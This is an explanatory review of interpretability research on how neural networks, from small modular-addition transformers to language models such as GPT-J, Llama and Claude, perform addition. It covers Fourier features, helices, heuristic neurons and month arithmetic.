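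Another test used the correct answer's score, which the Pizza method multiplies by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Take the single-frequency example modulo 7 again, with four sums that all give 2:

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The network with fixed attention showed the Pizza pattern. Zhong and colleagues reduced its embedding to a single circle and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With only that circle, the network was 32.8% accurate overall and got every answer wrong when a and b were certain distances apart. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on this distance.

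They then trained networks that mixed ordinary and fixed attention in different proportions. Most networks used the Clock method when attention was mostly ordinary and the Pizza method when it was mostly fixed, with a sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched to Clock. Some networks seemed to use the Clock method on some circles and the Pizza method on others.

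These comparisons cover only networks with clean circles in their embeddings. Among transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% of those with one layer met the criterion for clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In the others, which did not look like the network that researchers had solved, the numbers lay along lines or on looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study. Some of these networks may still use ordinary Fourier features, because a plot whose axes mix waves of different frequencies also shows looping curves.

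### The case that they are one algorithm

If small networks learn different algorithms for the same task, an analyst may have to start over with each network. Many researchers hope that networks trained on similar data reach similar solutions, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. The Clock and Pizza algorithms looked like a counterexample, but a group based mainly at McGill University has argued since 2025 that they are not.

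McCracken and colleagues looked at what the neurons receive before ReLU is applied. In every design they tried, the input to most neurons in the first neuron layer was close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

where n is the modulus, f is the neuron's frequency, and φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. This is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. In the Clock account, attention has already supplied some products by this point. Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons with formulas that include products, but they fitted the neurons' activity after ReLU, which creates products itself. The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the main disagreement is over the two attention heads that Nanda and colleagues described as multiplying.

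The shifts φ₁ and φ₂ also matter. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the shifts are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, those neurons receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza method's starting point. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons receive both points separately, and the possible inputs form the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's single point at the summed angle.

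They tested this on the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, and both plots showed a filled disc. They also trained hundreds of networks modulo 59 and recorded which pair of numbers made each neuron fire most strongly. In networks with ordinary attention and in those with fixed attention, a and b had nearly the same angle in most of these pairs, and the two distributions were almost identical. A network with no attention that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, produced the doughnut. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

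McCracken and colleagues describe the shared algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and if it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller divisors to use this way. Instead, each neuron fires when the answer lies in a particular stretch of the circle at its frequency, and only the correct answer fits all the frequencies.

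They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. If each frequency contributes a wave of height 1, their formula shows that four randomly chosen frequencies are enough at modulus 113 to give the right answer at least a 50% chance of beating every wrong answer by 0.4. At a modulus of about a million, twelve are enough to give it at least the same chance of a lead of 1.2. The number of frequencies in their trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

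Zhong and colleagues still measured different behavior in their two networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues suggest an explanation in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They describe both networks as having Pizza-like neurons in the first layer, with Clock-like products emerging in deeper layers and in the output scores. A network with ordinary attention could therefore start from the same disc and still produce scores that depend little on the distance between a and b.

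If so, the two sides agree on many measurements and mainly disagree about how different two networks must be to count as running different algorithms. The remainder description would fit almost any network whose neurons each respond to one stretch of a circle, so it doesn't settle how a particular network adds. McCracken and colleagues also use this description to link modular addition to the shuffle networks, relying on the coset account that Wu and colleagues had disputed.

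Both sides confirm the circles, the small set of frequencies and the final scoring by waves that Nanda and colleagues reported. They disagree about how the network combines the two angles, particularly whether attention does any of the multiplying.

### Looking up a variable before adding

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a network to look up a variable's value as well as add. Given c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, for example, it has to answer 36. The numbers run from 0 to 58, and there are twelve possible variable names. The network is a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a single block of 512 neurons.

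The network must look up the number a variable stands for and then add. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so 17 picks up a marker for b. The equals sign attends to the two terms being added and picks up the same marker. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number with the matching marker and copies 17. This is a variant of an induction head, a common circuit in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

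The neurons then add the two numbers in the same way whether they came from variables or appeared directly in the sum. Exoo and colleagues isolated the adding part and fed it every pair of numbers directly, and it was right on 99.94% of them. Each neuron's input before ReLU was almost exactly the sum of two waves, one for each number. The network learned to add plain numbers before it learned to use variables. It was also 99.4% accurate on additions that had been left out of training in every form.

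The Fourier features and the adding neurons therefore still appeared when the network had a second job. The attention in the last layer plays a different role from the one Nanda and colleagues described, because it fetches the two numbers and the neurons receive approximately the sum of their contributions. The arrangement also made the network easier to analyse. Attention can look up a variable without neurons, so the two jobs did not compete for the same neurons and there was little reason for superposition. Exoo and colleagues had also removed the neurons from the first layer, after finding that the task did not require them. Their detailed analysis covers one training run, though they expect it to hold for others.

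### The same numbers in two vocabularies

A network can also learn the same arithmetic twice, in two sets of symbols. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, kept the original modulus of 113 and transformer size, but used two "languages" that shared no symbols, so each had its own for the numbers in both inputs and answers. They trained networks on addition alone and on four other sets of operations, and analysed 20 successful networks for each set.

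All of these networks used Fourier features, and deleting the relevant frequencies lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every case. The networks that learned only addition used nearly the same small set of internal directions to store answers in both languages, but the direction for a given number differed between languages. The average cosine similarity between matching numbers was 0.015, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

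The symmetry of addition explains how this can happen. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2. Tripling every number turns this into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. Tripling keeps every other sum correct too, so learning only addition does not determine which number in one language matches which number in the other. Modulo 113, there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers of one language and keep every sum correct.

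Subtraction removes some of this freedom, because a − a = 0 in any labelling, so zero has to stay zero. Taking the larger of two numbers removes all of it, because only one labelling preserves the order from 0 to 112. When Riemenschneider and Frank trained networks on both addition and taking the larger number, the similarity between matching numbers rose to 0.843.

The type of algorithm stayed the same after the change, but an analyst who had worked out which direction stood for which number in one language could not assume the same mapping in the other. The symmetry that made waves the natural coordinates for addition did not determine the positions of individual numbers.

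### Drawing the answer

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of network, a diffusion model, to add modulo 23 with pictures. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Handwritten letters from A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives pictures of two letters and has to draw the letter for their sum, and a separate image classifier reads the drawing. The researchers chose modular addition because its solutions were already well understood, so they knew what to look for.

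When each number always had the same picture, the model grokked and used mainly four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. The attention weights and the information that attention copied each contained waves in one of the two numbers. The signal reaching the neurons consisted mostly of products of two waves, in the combinations that the identities for adding angles require. This is the multiplication by attention that Nanda and colleagues described and that the McGill group did not find in its networks. The McGill group's conclusion that the Clock doesn't occur in practice may therefore hold only for the kinds of network the group studied.

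When Kim and colleagues then used 256 different pictures for each number, the original account described only part of the process. Early in the drawing, the model's activity was concentrated on a few frequencies, and it worked out which letter to draw. Later, as the model refined the picture, the concentration mostly disappeared. To locate the change, the researchers gave the model a picture of a wrong answer with different amounts of noise and checked whether it could still correct the mistake. The point at which it no longer could matched the point they had predicted from the frequencies (R² = 0.84). The model had two jobs, computing and drawing, and did them at different times, so an analyst who examined only the late steps would have seen little sign of the algorithm. Kim and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply beyond modular addition.

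### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In all of these networks, each symbol or picture always stands for the same number, so the network can learn an angle for it once and reuse it. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that read sequences of about 200 short equations, such as "ab = c", written with 16 letters whose meanings change with every sequence. The network has to work out what the letters do from earlier equations in the same sequence. Each equation comes from a small group, such as clock arithmetic with three to ten hours or the symmetries of a triangle, square or pentagon.

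Todd and colleagues found no Fourier solution. Their main network, with four layers, relied instead on several strategies that need no knowledge of what a letter stands for:

- It copies the answer if the same equation has appeared before, or if the equation has appeared with its two letters swapped. One attention head does most of this, and it will copy a wrong answer if the researchers insert one.
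- It recognises the identity, the letter that leaves others unchanged, like zero in addition. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity, which leaves the right answer.
- It eliminates impossible answers. If p, q and r form a group and the sequence contains "pp = q" and "pr = p", then "pq" can only be r, because p never gives the same answer with two different partners.

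They tested the elimination strategy by patching. They copied a 16-dimensional part of the network's activity, which seemed to hold the list of letters in the group, from one sequence into another. The network then gave the answer expected from the copied list 99.8% of the time. It also performed almost perfectly on groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training.

This explanation is less complete than the one for modular addition. When copying was impossible, the network's accuracy averaged 87.3% over sequences of different lengths. Recognising the identity could solve 28.7% of these problems, elimination another 39.1%, and chaining two known equations a further 16.9%. But the network was right only about 60% of the time on sequences designed to test chaining, and Todd and colleagues did not trace how it chains equations.

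The tasks here were as symmetric as modular addition, and their mathematics was as familiar. The Fourier features disappeared because an embedding can't store an angle for a letter whose meaning keeps changing. Researchers could still identify much of what the network did, but they had to design a separate set of sequences for each strategy they suspected, and no single formula describes the result.

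## How language models add ordinary numbers

The networks discussed so far all learned from data that researchers had made for one small task. Language models learn from ordinary text, of which sums are a tiny part. The neurons that help to add can also serve unrelated tasks, and weight decay does not strip such a model down to the parts that add. Unlike modular addition, ordinary addition also doesn't wrap around. For example, 95 + 20 is 115, but a model that tracked only positions on a circle of 100 would answer 15.

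Language models also make mistakes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. An explanation of its arithmetic therefore has to account for its errors too.

Researchers still had two of the conveniences of the small network. GPT-J has a single token for each number up to 361, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has one for each number up to 999, so these models can produce a whole answer in one step. Researchers can also test a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, though those tests don't cover anything else the same neurons do.

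### Short waves and long waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues further trained GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260. The sums were phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model then answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly.

To follow the calculation, they worked out what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was usually wrong, but often within 10 of the right one. They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every candidate number. Some parts of the model raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 +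 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers.

A Fourier transform of these scores separated the two effects. The rough size of the answer appeared as long waves, which rise and fall slowly as the candidate number increases. The remainders appeared as a few short waves, which repeat after about 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. When the answer was 108, the sum of the five strongest waves was enough to identify it.

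The researchers then filtered out the long or the short waves and measured accuracy on the test sums. The unfiltered model scored 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors fit this division of labour. Without long waves in the MLP layers, it tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

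The short waves came from the model's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it reached only 94.44% accuracy and showed no short waves. GPT-2-small reached 53.95% from a random start, but 100% in all five runs when it was given frozen number embeddings from a text-trained model.

Unlike most language models analysed in this way, GPT-2-XL had extra training in arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which had no extra training, after showing each model four worked examples. They could not look inside OpenAI's GPT-4, but every error it made on these sums was a multiple of 10. A model that gets the last digit from short waves and the size of the answer from a less exact method would be expected to make such errors, though other methods could also produce them.

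### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They examined the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. In GPT-J, they found that a number's representation after the first layer contains waves, as in the earlier work, and also a part that changes almost linearly with the number. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, like the thread of a screw. They therefore modelled the representation of a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

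The researchers tested the fit by patching. If the model is adding 12 and 59, for example, they replace its activity at the first number with the fitted helix for 36 and measure how much the score for 95 rises. Averaged over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each method worked best, copying the model's real activity raised the score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions along which the activity varies most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. These tests used only sums that the model gets right.

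The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the representation of a number probably contains structure that the helix misses.

For 36 + 59, the angles work as they do in the small network:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, after whole turns | Meaning of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
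| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The period-10 angle alone identifies the last digit, so the periods 2 and 5 look redundant. They help in the way that extra frequencies help the small network, by widening the margin. If the four waves counted equally (a simplification) and the model scored candidates as the small network does, the scores would be:

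| Candidate | 95 | 94 or 96 | 93 or 97 | 90 or 100 | 85 or 105 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.00 | 1.12 | 1.49 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 4.00 |

The correct answer, 95, scores clearly higher than the numbers right next to it. The strongest wrong answers nearby are 85 and 105, which are off by 10. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The waves can't distinguish 95 from 195, so the linear part of the helix has to separate them.

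In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through four steps. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's position. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect. When the researchers kept 1% of the neurons (4,587) and held the others at their average activity, the model still completed 80% of the prompts.

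They then replaced the input to each of those neurons with a formula combining linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. This kept about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs, so using the formulas alone would give correct answers to roughly 60% of the prompts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the identities for adding angles. Their evidence is a helix for a + b at the last position. This doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because the Pizza method also ends with waves in a + b. They acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods the model uses, and that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

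The two papers also differ somewhat on which layers compute the sum. Zhou and colleagues found that the attention layers of GPT-2-XL supply most of the short waves, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs build the sum. These findings may be compatible, because five of the 20 important heads in GPT-J take the finished helix from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. Measuring what each layer adds to the scores would count that result as the heads' own contribution.

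### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, the main case, the numbers and the answers ran up to 1,000.

To find the parts of the model that matter, they first replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. With everything outside this circuit held at its average activity, the correct answer's score relative to the highest score averaged 96% of its original value. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to keep most of that score. As in the helix work, the researchers used only problems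 that the model had answered correctly.

Next they plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, so it helps the model compute 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond to an even first number, to answers with a particular remainder, or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and the collection a "bag of heuristics". They counted a neuron as following a rule if its strongest inputs overlapped with the rule's inputs by more than 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

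On this account, a model can get 36 + 59 right without any neuron computing the exact sum, because several neurons each favor a different set of answers that includes the right one. Suppose that one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 80 to 110, another raises multiples of 5, a third raises odd numbers and a fourth raises answers from 90 to 100. These rules are illustrative, but they are of the kinds that the researchers found. The first three neurons leave 85, 95 and 105 tied, and the fourth breaks the tie by raising only 95.

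Two interventions support this. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that match their rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and harmed other problems less. Switching off a few neurons per layer whose rules apply to a particular problem damaged the answer far more than switching off the same number with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

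Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected errors where too few rules apply. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons contributed modestly less in total to the correct answer, and some failed to fire even though the problem fit their rule.

In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000, the rules accumulated gradually, and switching them off reduced accuracy at every stage. They did not replace an earlier method, whereas in the small network the rotation algorithm replaced memorised answers.

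### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. Because superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, they trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million rarely active features that are easier to label. For each prompt, they then drew a graph of which features influence which others on the way to the answer. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

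In the graph for 36 + 59, two paths run in parallel. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The rough path is off by 3, but the two paths together still give 95, because every other number ending in 5 is at least 7 away from 92.

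This resembles the split between long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. The middle step on the exact path is new, and Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. They found that the entry for 6 and 9 also helped to predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the last digit again comes from adding 6 and 9. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

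### Whether the accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so at most one of the two papers can be right wherever they truly disagree. But they mostly describe different levels of the model. The helix is a claim about how the residual stream represents numbers, while the heuristics are claims about when individual neurons fire. A neuron that responds near the peak of a sum's period-2 wave fires on even sums or on odd ones. A neuron that combines the period-100 wave with the straight line fires on a range of sums. The rules in the worked example above are roughly how the four rows of the angle table would appear in the firing of single neurons.

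Even Claude's table entry for 6 and 9 could be made of waves. A wave in a + b has the same value for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, but the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can differ between them. Suppose a neuron receives a wave in a that peaks when a ends in 6, plus a wave in b that peaks when b ends in 9, both with period 10 and amplitude 1. The total is 2 when both peak. Any other pair of last digits gives at most 1.81, and 7 + 8 gives 1.62. If the neuron activates only above 1.9, it responds to that one combination of last digits. Its input would have the form that McCracken and colleagues reported in small modular addition networks. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this, and their replacement model is built to favour features that fire rarely, so it may break a smooth pattern into separate entries.

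The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the mechanism is an algorithm. In the small network, too, each neuron responds to its own stretch of a circle, and someone looking at one neuron at a time could describe the network as a bag of heuristics. People call it an algorithm because one formula covers most of the neurons and reproduces the answer on every input. Neither group found such a formula in a language model. The helix leaves about a quarter of the chosen neurons' performance unexplained, and the rules have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use Fourier features, but consider them "only a partial view" of the mechanism because other features also contribute, especially across all four operations. Their account also fits the models' errors better, since an ideal Clock would make none.

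### Why the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100

The small network added modulo 113, so it was limited to waves that repeat a whole number of times in 113 steps, and it learned to use a few of them in each training run. Ordinary addition doesn't have this restriction, because the identities for adding angles hold for any period.

GPT-2-XL probably uses these periods because text writes numbers in decimal. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a mixture of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, plus a constant, and the outliers in GPT-2-XL were four of these five. Knowing a number's last digit, and whether it is even or round, helps a model predict text. It doesn't help with a table of sums if the network treats each number as a separate symbol, because the sums up to 260 are then the same whether people count in tens or in twelves. This would explain why the GPT-2-XL trained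 only on sums developed no decimal waves.

The role of the waves still has to be explained, since a model could add ordinary numbers along the straight line of the helix without multiplying anything. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the line is too noisy. They compare it to a slide rule, which gives a rough answer, whereas decimal digits give an exact one. Their preliminary test suggests that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it relied on the line.

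The evidence for the period of 100 is weaker than for the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly because people count in tens, and they were cautious about long waves in general. A straight line also produces long waves in a Fourier transform, so the two are hard to tell apart over a limited range of numbers.

### The same sum in words, code and pictures

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether language models use the same neurons for a calculation when it is written in different formats. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, then ranked the neurons separately for each format and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and fell as they added lower-ranked ones, so the formats share a small core of neurons. The shared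 neurons also mostly followed the same kind of rule in each format.

They then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The result is strong evidence that the late neurons do the same job in every format. It is weaker evidence about the cause of a failure, because those neurons help to write the answer, and activity copied from a correct run already contains much of it.

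In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions with numbers from 0 to 99, either as text or as an image of the same text. For each combination of operation and format, they searched for 22 directions in the model's activity such that swapping the activity along them between two problems swaps the answers. The directions that worked for text worked only partly for images. Reusing directions across formats for the same operation recovered 53.2% of the effect, or 91.4% after a single rotation and rescaling.

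Numbers thus form nearly the same shape in both formats, but the shape is oriented differently in each. Riemenschneider and Frank found something similar in their two-vocabulary networks, but ordinary addition lacks the symmetry that explained their result. In Gemma, the orientations may differ simply because text and images enter the model by different routes.

### What carried over from the small network

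Language models also use periodic features to add, and the periods are more predictable than in the modular addition network. In at least one language model, neurons are also grouped by period. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model also uses these 28 neurons for months, weekdays and hours. They fall into separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a wave with one period. Most neurons in the modular addition network likewise specialised in one frequency.

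The habit of testing by intervention transferred as well. All of these teams removed or replaced internal activity and checked the model's answers, which is how Nanda and colleagues supported their claim. But the language-model tests leave much more unexplained:

| | Modular addition network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | nearly 100% | 77% to 98% on sums of numbers from 0 to 99 |
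| Neurons described | 433 of 512, each by a formula with one frequency | 91% of the most important neurons, each by at least one loose rule |
| Result of replacing neurons with formulas | loss rose by 3% | about a quarter of the performance disappeared |
| Inputs examined | all of them | all small sums, or samples of larger ones |

The two figures for neurons are similar but measure different things. In the small network, a formula had to explain more than 85% of a neuron's variation, whereas in the language model a rule needed only a 60% overlap with a neuron's strongest inputs. The language-model figure also leaves out neurons the researchers had already judged unimportant.

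A single sparse set of waves did not explain addition equally well in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Juan and colleagues found that swapping the 11 of 22 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered 84% of the effect of swapping all 22. In Gemma4-12B-it, the same test recovered 23%. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, while Llama has one token for each number in this range, so the gap may reflect how the models write numbers as much as how they add. Gemma also holds information about the next digit before writing it. When two answers share a first digit, swapping the activity along 13 of the directions left that digit unchanged and changed the next one as expected in 77.6% of cases. The modular addition network has no corresponding step because its answer is always a single symbol.

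Researchers also did not find one algorithm that does all the adding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is normal for language models. On their account, many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability produce a model's outputs, and several combinations of them can be good enough for the same task. The heuristics fit that description, since the model usually stayed accurate when any one type was removed. This redundancy was limited, though, because disabling a few dozen well-chosen neurons in each layer was enough to ruin an answer.

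The Claude study is the least complete of these accounts, although it covers the most capable model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanism. Each graph also explains only one prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish explaining a single prompt from analyzing the whole model, and think interference between features that share the same weights is a central obstacle to moving from the first to the second. The modular addition network had more neurons than it needed, so its analysts hardly had to deal with interference.

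## How a language model adds months and weekdays

Calendar and clock arithmetic wraps around. August is month 8, and six months later is month 14, which is February. Answering "what month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12. Weekday questions are addition modulo 7, and 24-hour clock questions are addition modulo 24. Language models learn to answer such questions from ordinary text, so the questions are the closest natural counterpart of modular addition and a good test of the transfer claim.

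### Circles in the calendar

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues gave researchers a reason to expect that a language model would answer these questions with the small network's algorithm. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for any one input. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and looked at the activity each group rebuilt. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the weekdays in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. In Mistral 7B, the word "winter" fell between December and January.

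They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Four months from January is", counting only month names as possible answers. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right and Mistral 7B got 125. On the 49 weekday questions, Llama got 29 right and Mistral got 31.

To test whether the models used the circles, the researchers moved the activity at the word for the starting day or month to another day's or month's place on the circle. They set the rest of the activity there to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the activity at that word. They also found a circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral 7B, after subtracting everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. They suggested that the models might use the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

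On that view, the months sit 30 degrees apart on a circle, with August at 240 degrees. Adding six months to August adds 180 degrees, for a total of 420. That is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February.

However, Engels and colleagues had shown that the models read the starting month from a circle, but not what they did with it afterwards. A model can have such a circle without being able to add with it. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it correctly answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about as many as random guessing would get.

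### Questions that wrap around

Feucht and colleagues studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, using months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, the model got 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions right. For numbers between one and two cycles, accuracy fell to 45–51%.

A circle has no starting point, so a model that rotates should find four months after November no harder than four months after January. Llama 3.1 8B found it much harder:

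| Questions, with up to two cycles added | Answer falls before the cycle restarts | Answer falls after it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

This pattern may not hold even for closely related models. Engels and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B 144 month questions, 78 of which went past December, and it got 77 of those 78 right. They worded their prompts differently and their scoring ignored any answer that wasn't a month, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even so, the results mean that we can't tell from accuracy alone how these models add months.

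Llama 3.1 8B also did poorly on explicit questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", including for k = 7, 12 and 24. It did worse on them than on the calendar questions even when Feucht and colleagues kept the sums in the same range. The model can therefore add months without being able to do modular addition in general.

### The layer where the answer appears

To find where the model combines the month with the number, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions in the model's activity that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. Suppose the model is reading "two months after April", and the researchers replace its activity along those directions with the activity from "six months after October". If the directions carry the starting month, the model should now answer December, two months after October.

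At the last position in the prompt, just before the MLP of layer 18, eight directions were enough to swap the starting month with 93.4% success, and another eight swapped the number to add with 97.5% success. Just after that MLP, success in swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, but the answer could now be swapped with 85.2% success. For weekdays, all three swaps succeeded more than 98% of the time. Hours and ordinary sums followed the same pattern, although the two numbers in ordinary sums were harder to separate (62% and 64%). The researchers ran the search separately for each task, so finding the same layer every time suggests a shared mechanism.

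They then used the method of Engels and colleagues to look for the month and weekday circles. They found the circle throughout the model at the word for the starting month or day. At the last position, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18.

The failure to find a circle at layer 18 is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the search could have missed one. The method searches only the five directions along which the activity varies most, and in Mistral 7B the answer's circle became visible only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the contributions of the inputs.

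### Swapping sums and months

Stronger evidence came from swapping the model's internal activity between different kinds of question. If the model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, its activity after layer 18 should be interchangeable with its activity on "6 + 8 =".

Feucht and colleagues first copied activity from ordinary sums into calendar questions. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into any month question should produce February. The model gave the name of a month rather than the number 14. The copying worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks, and for months it worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention.

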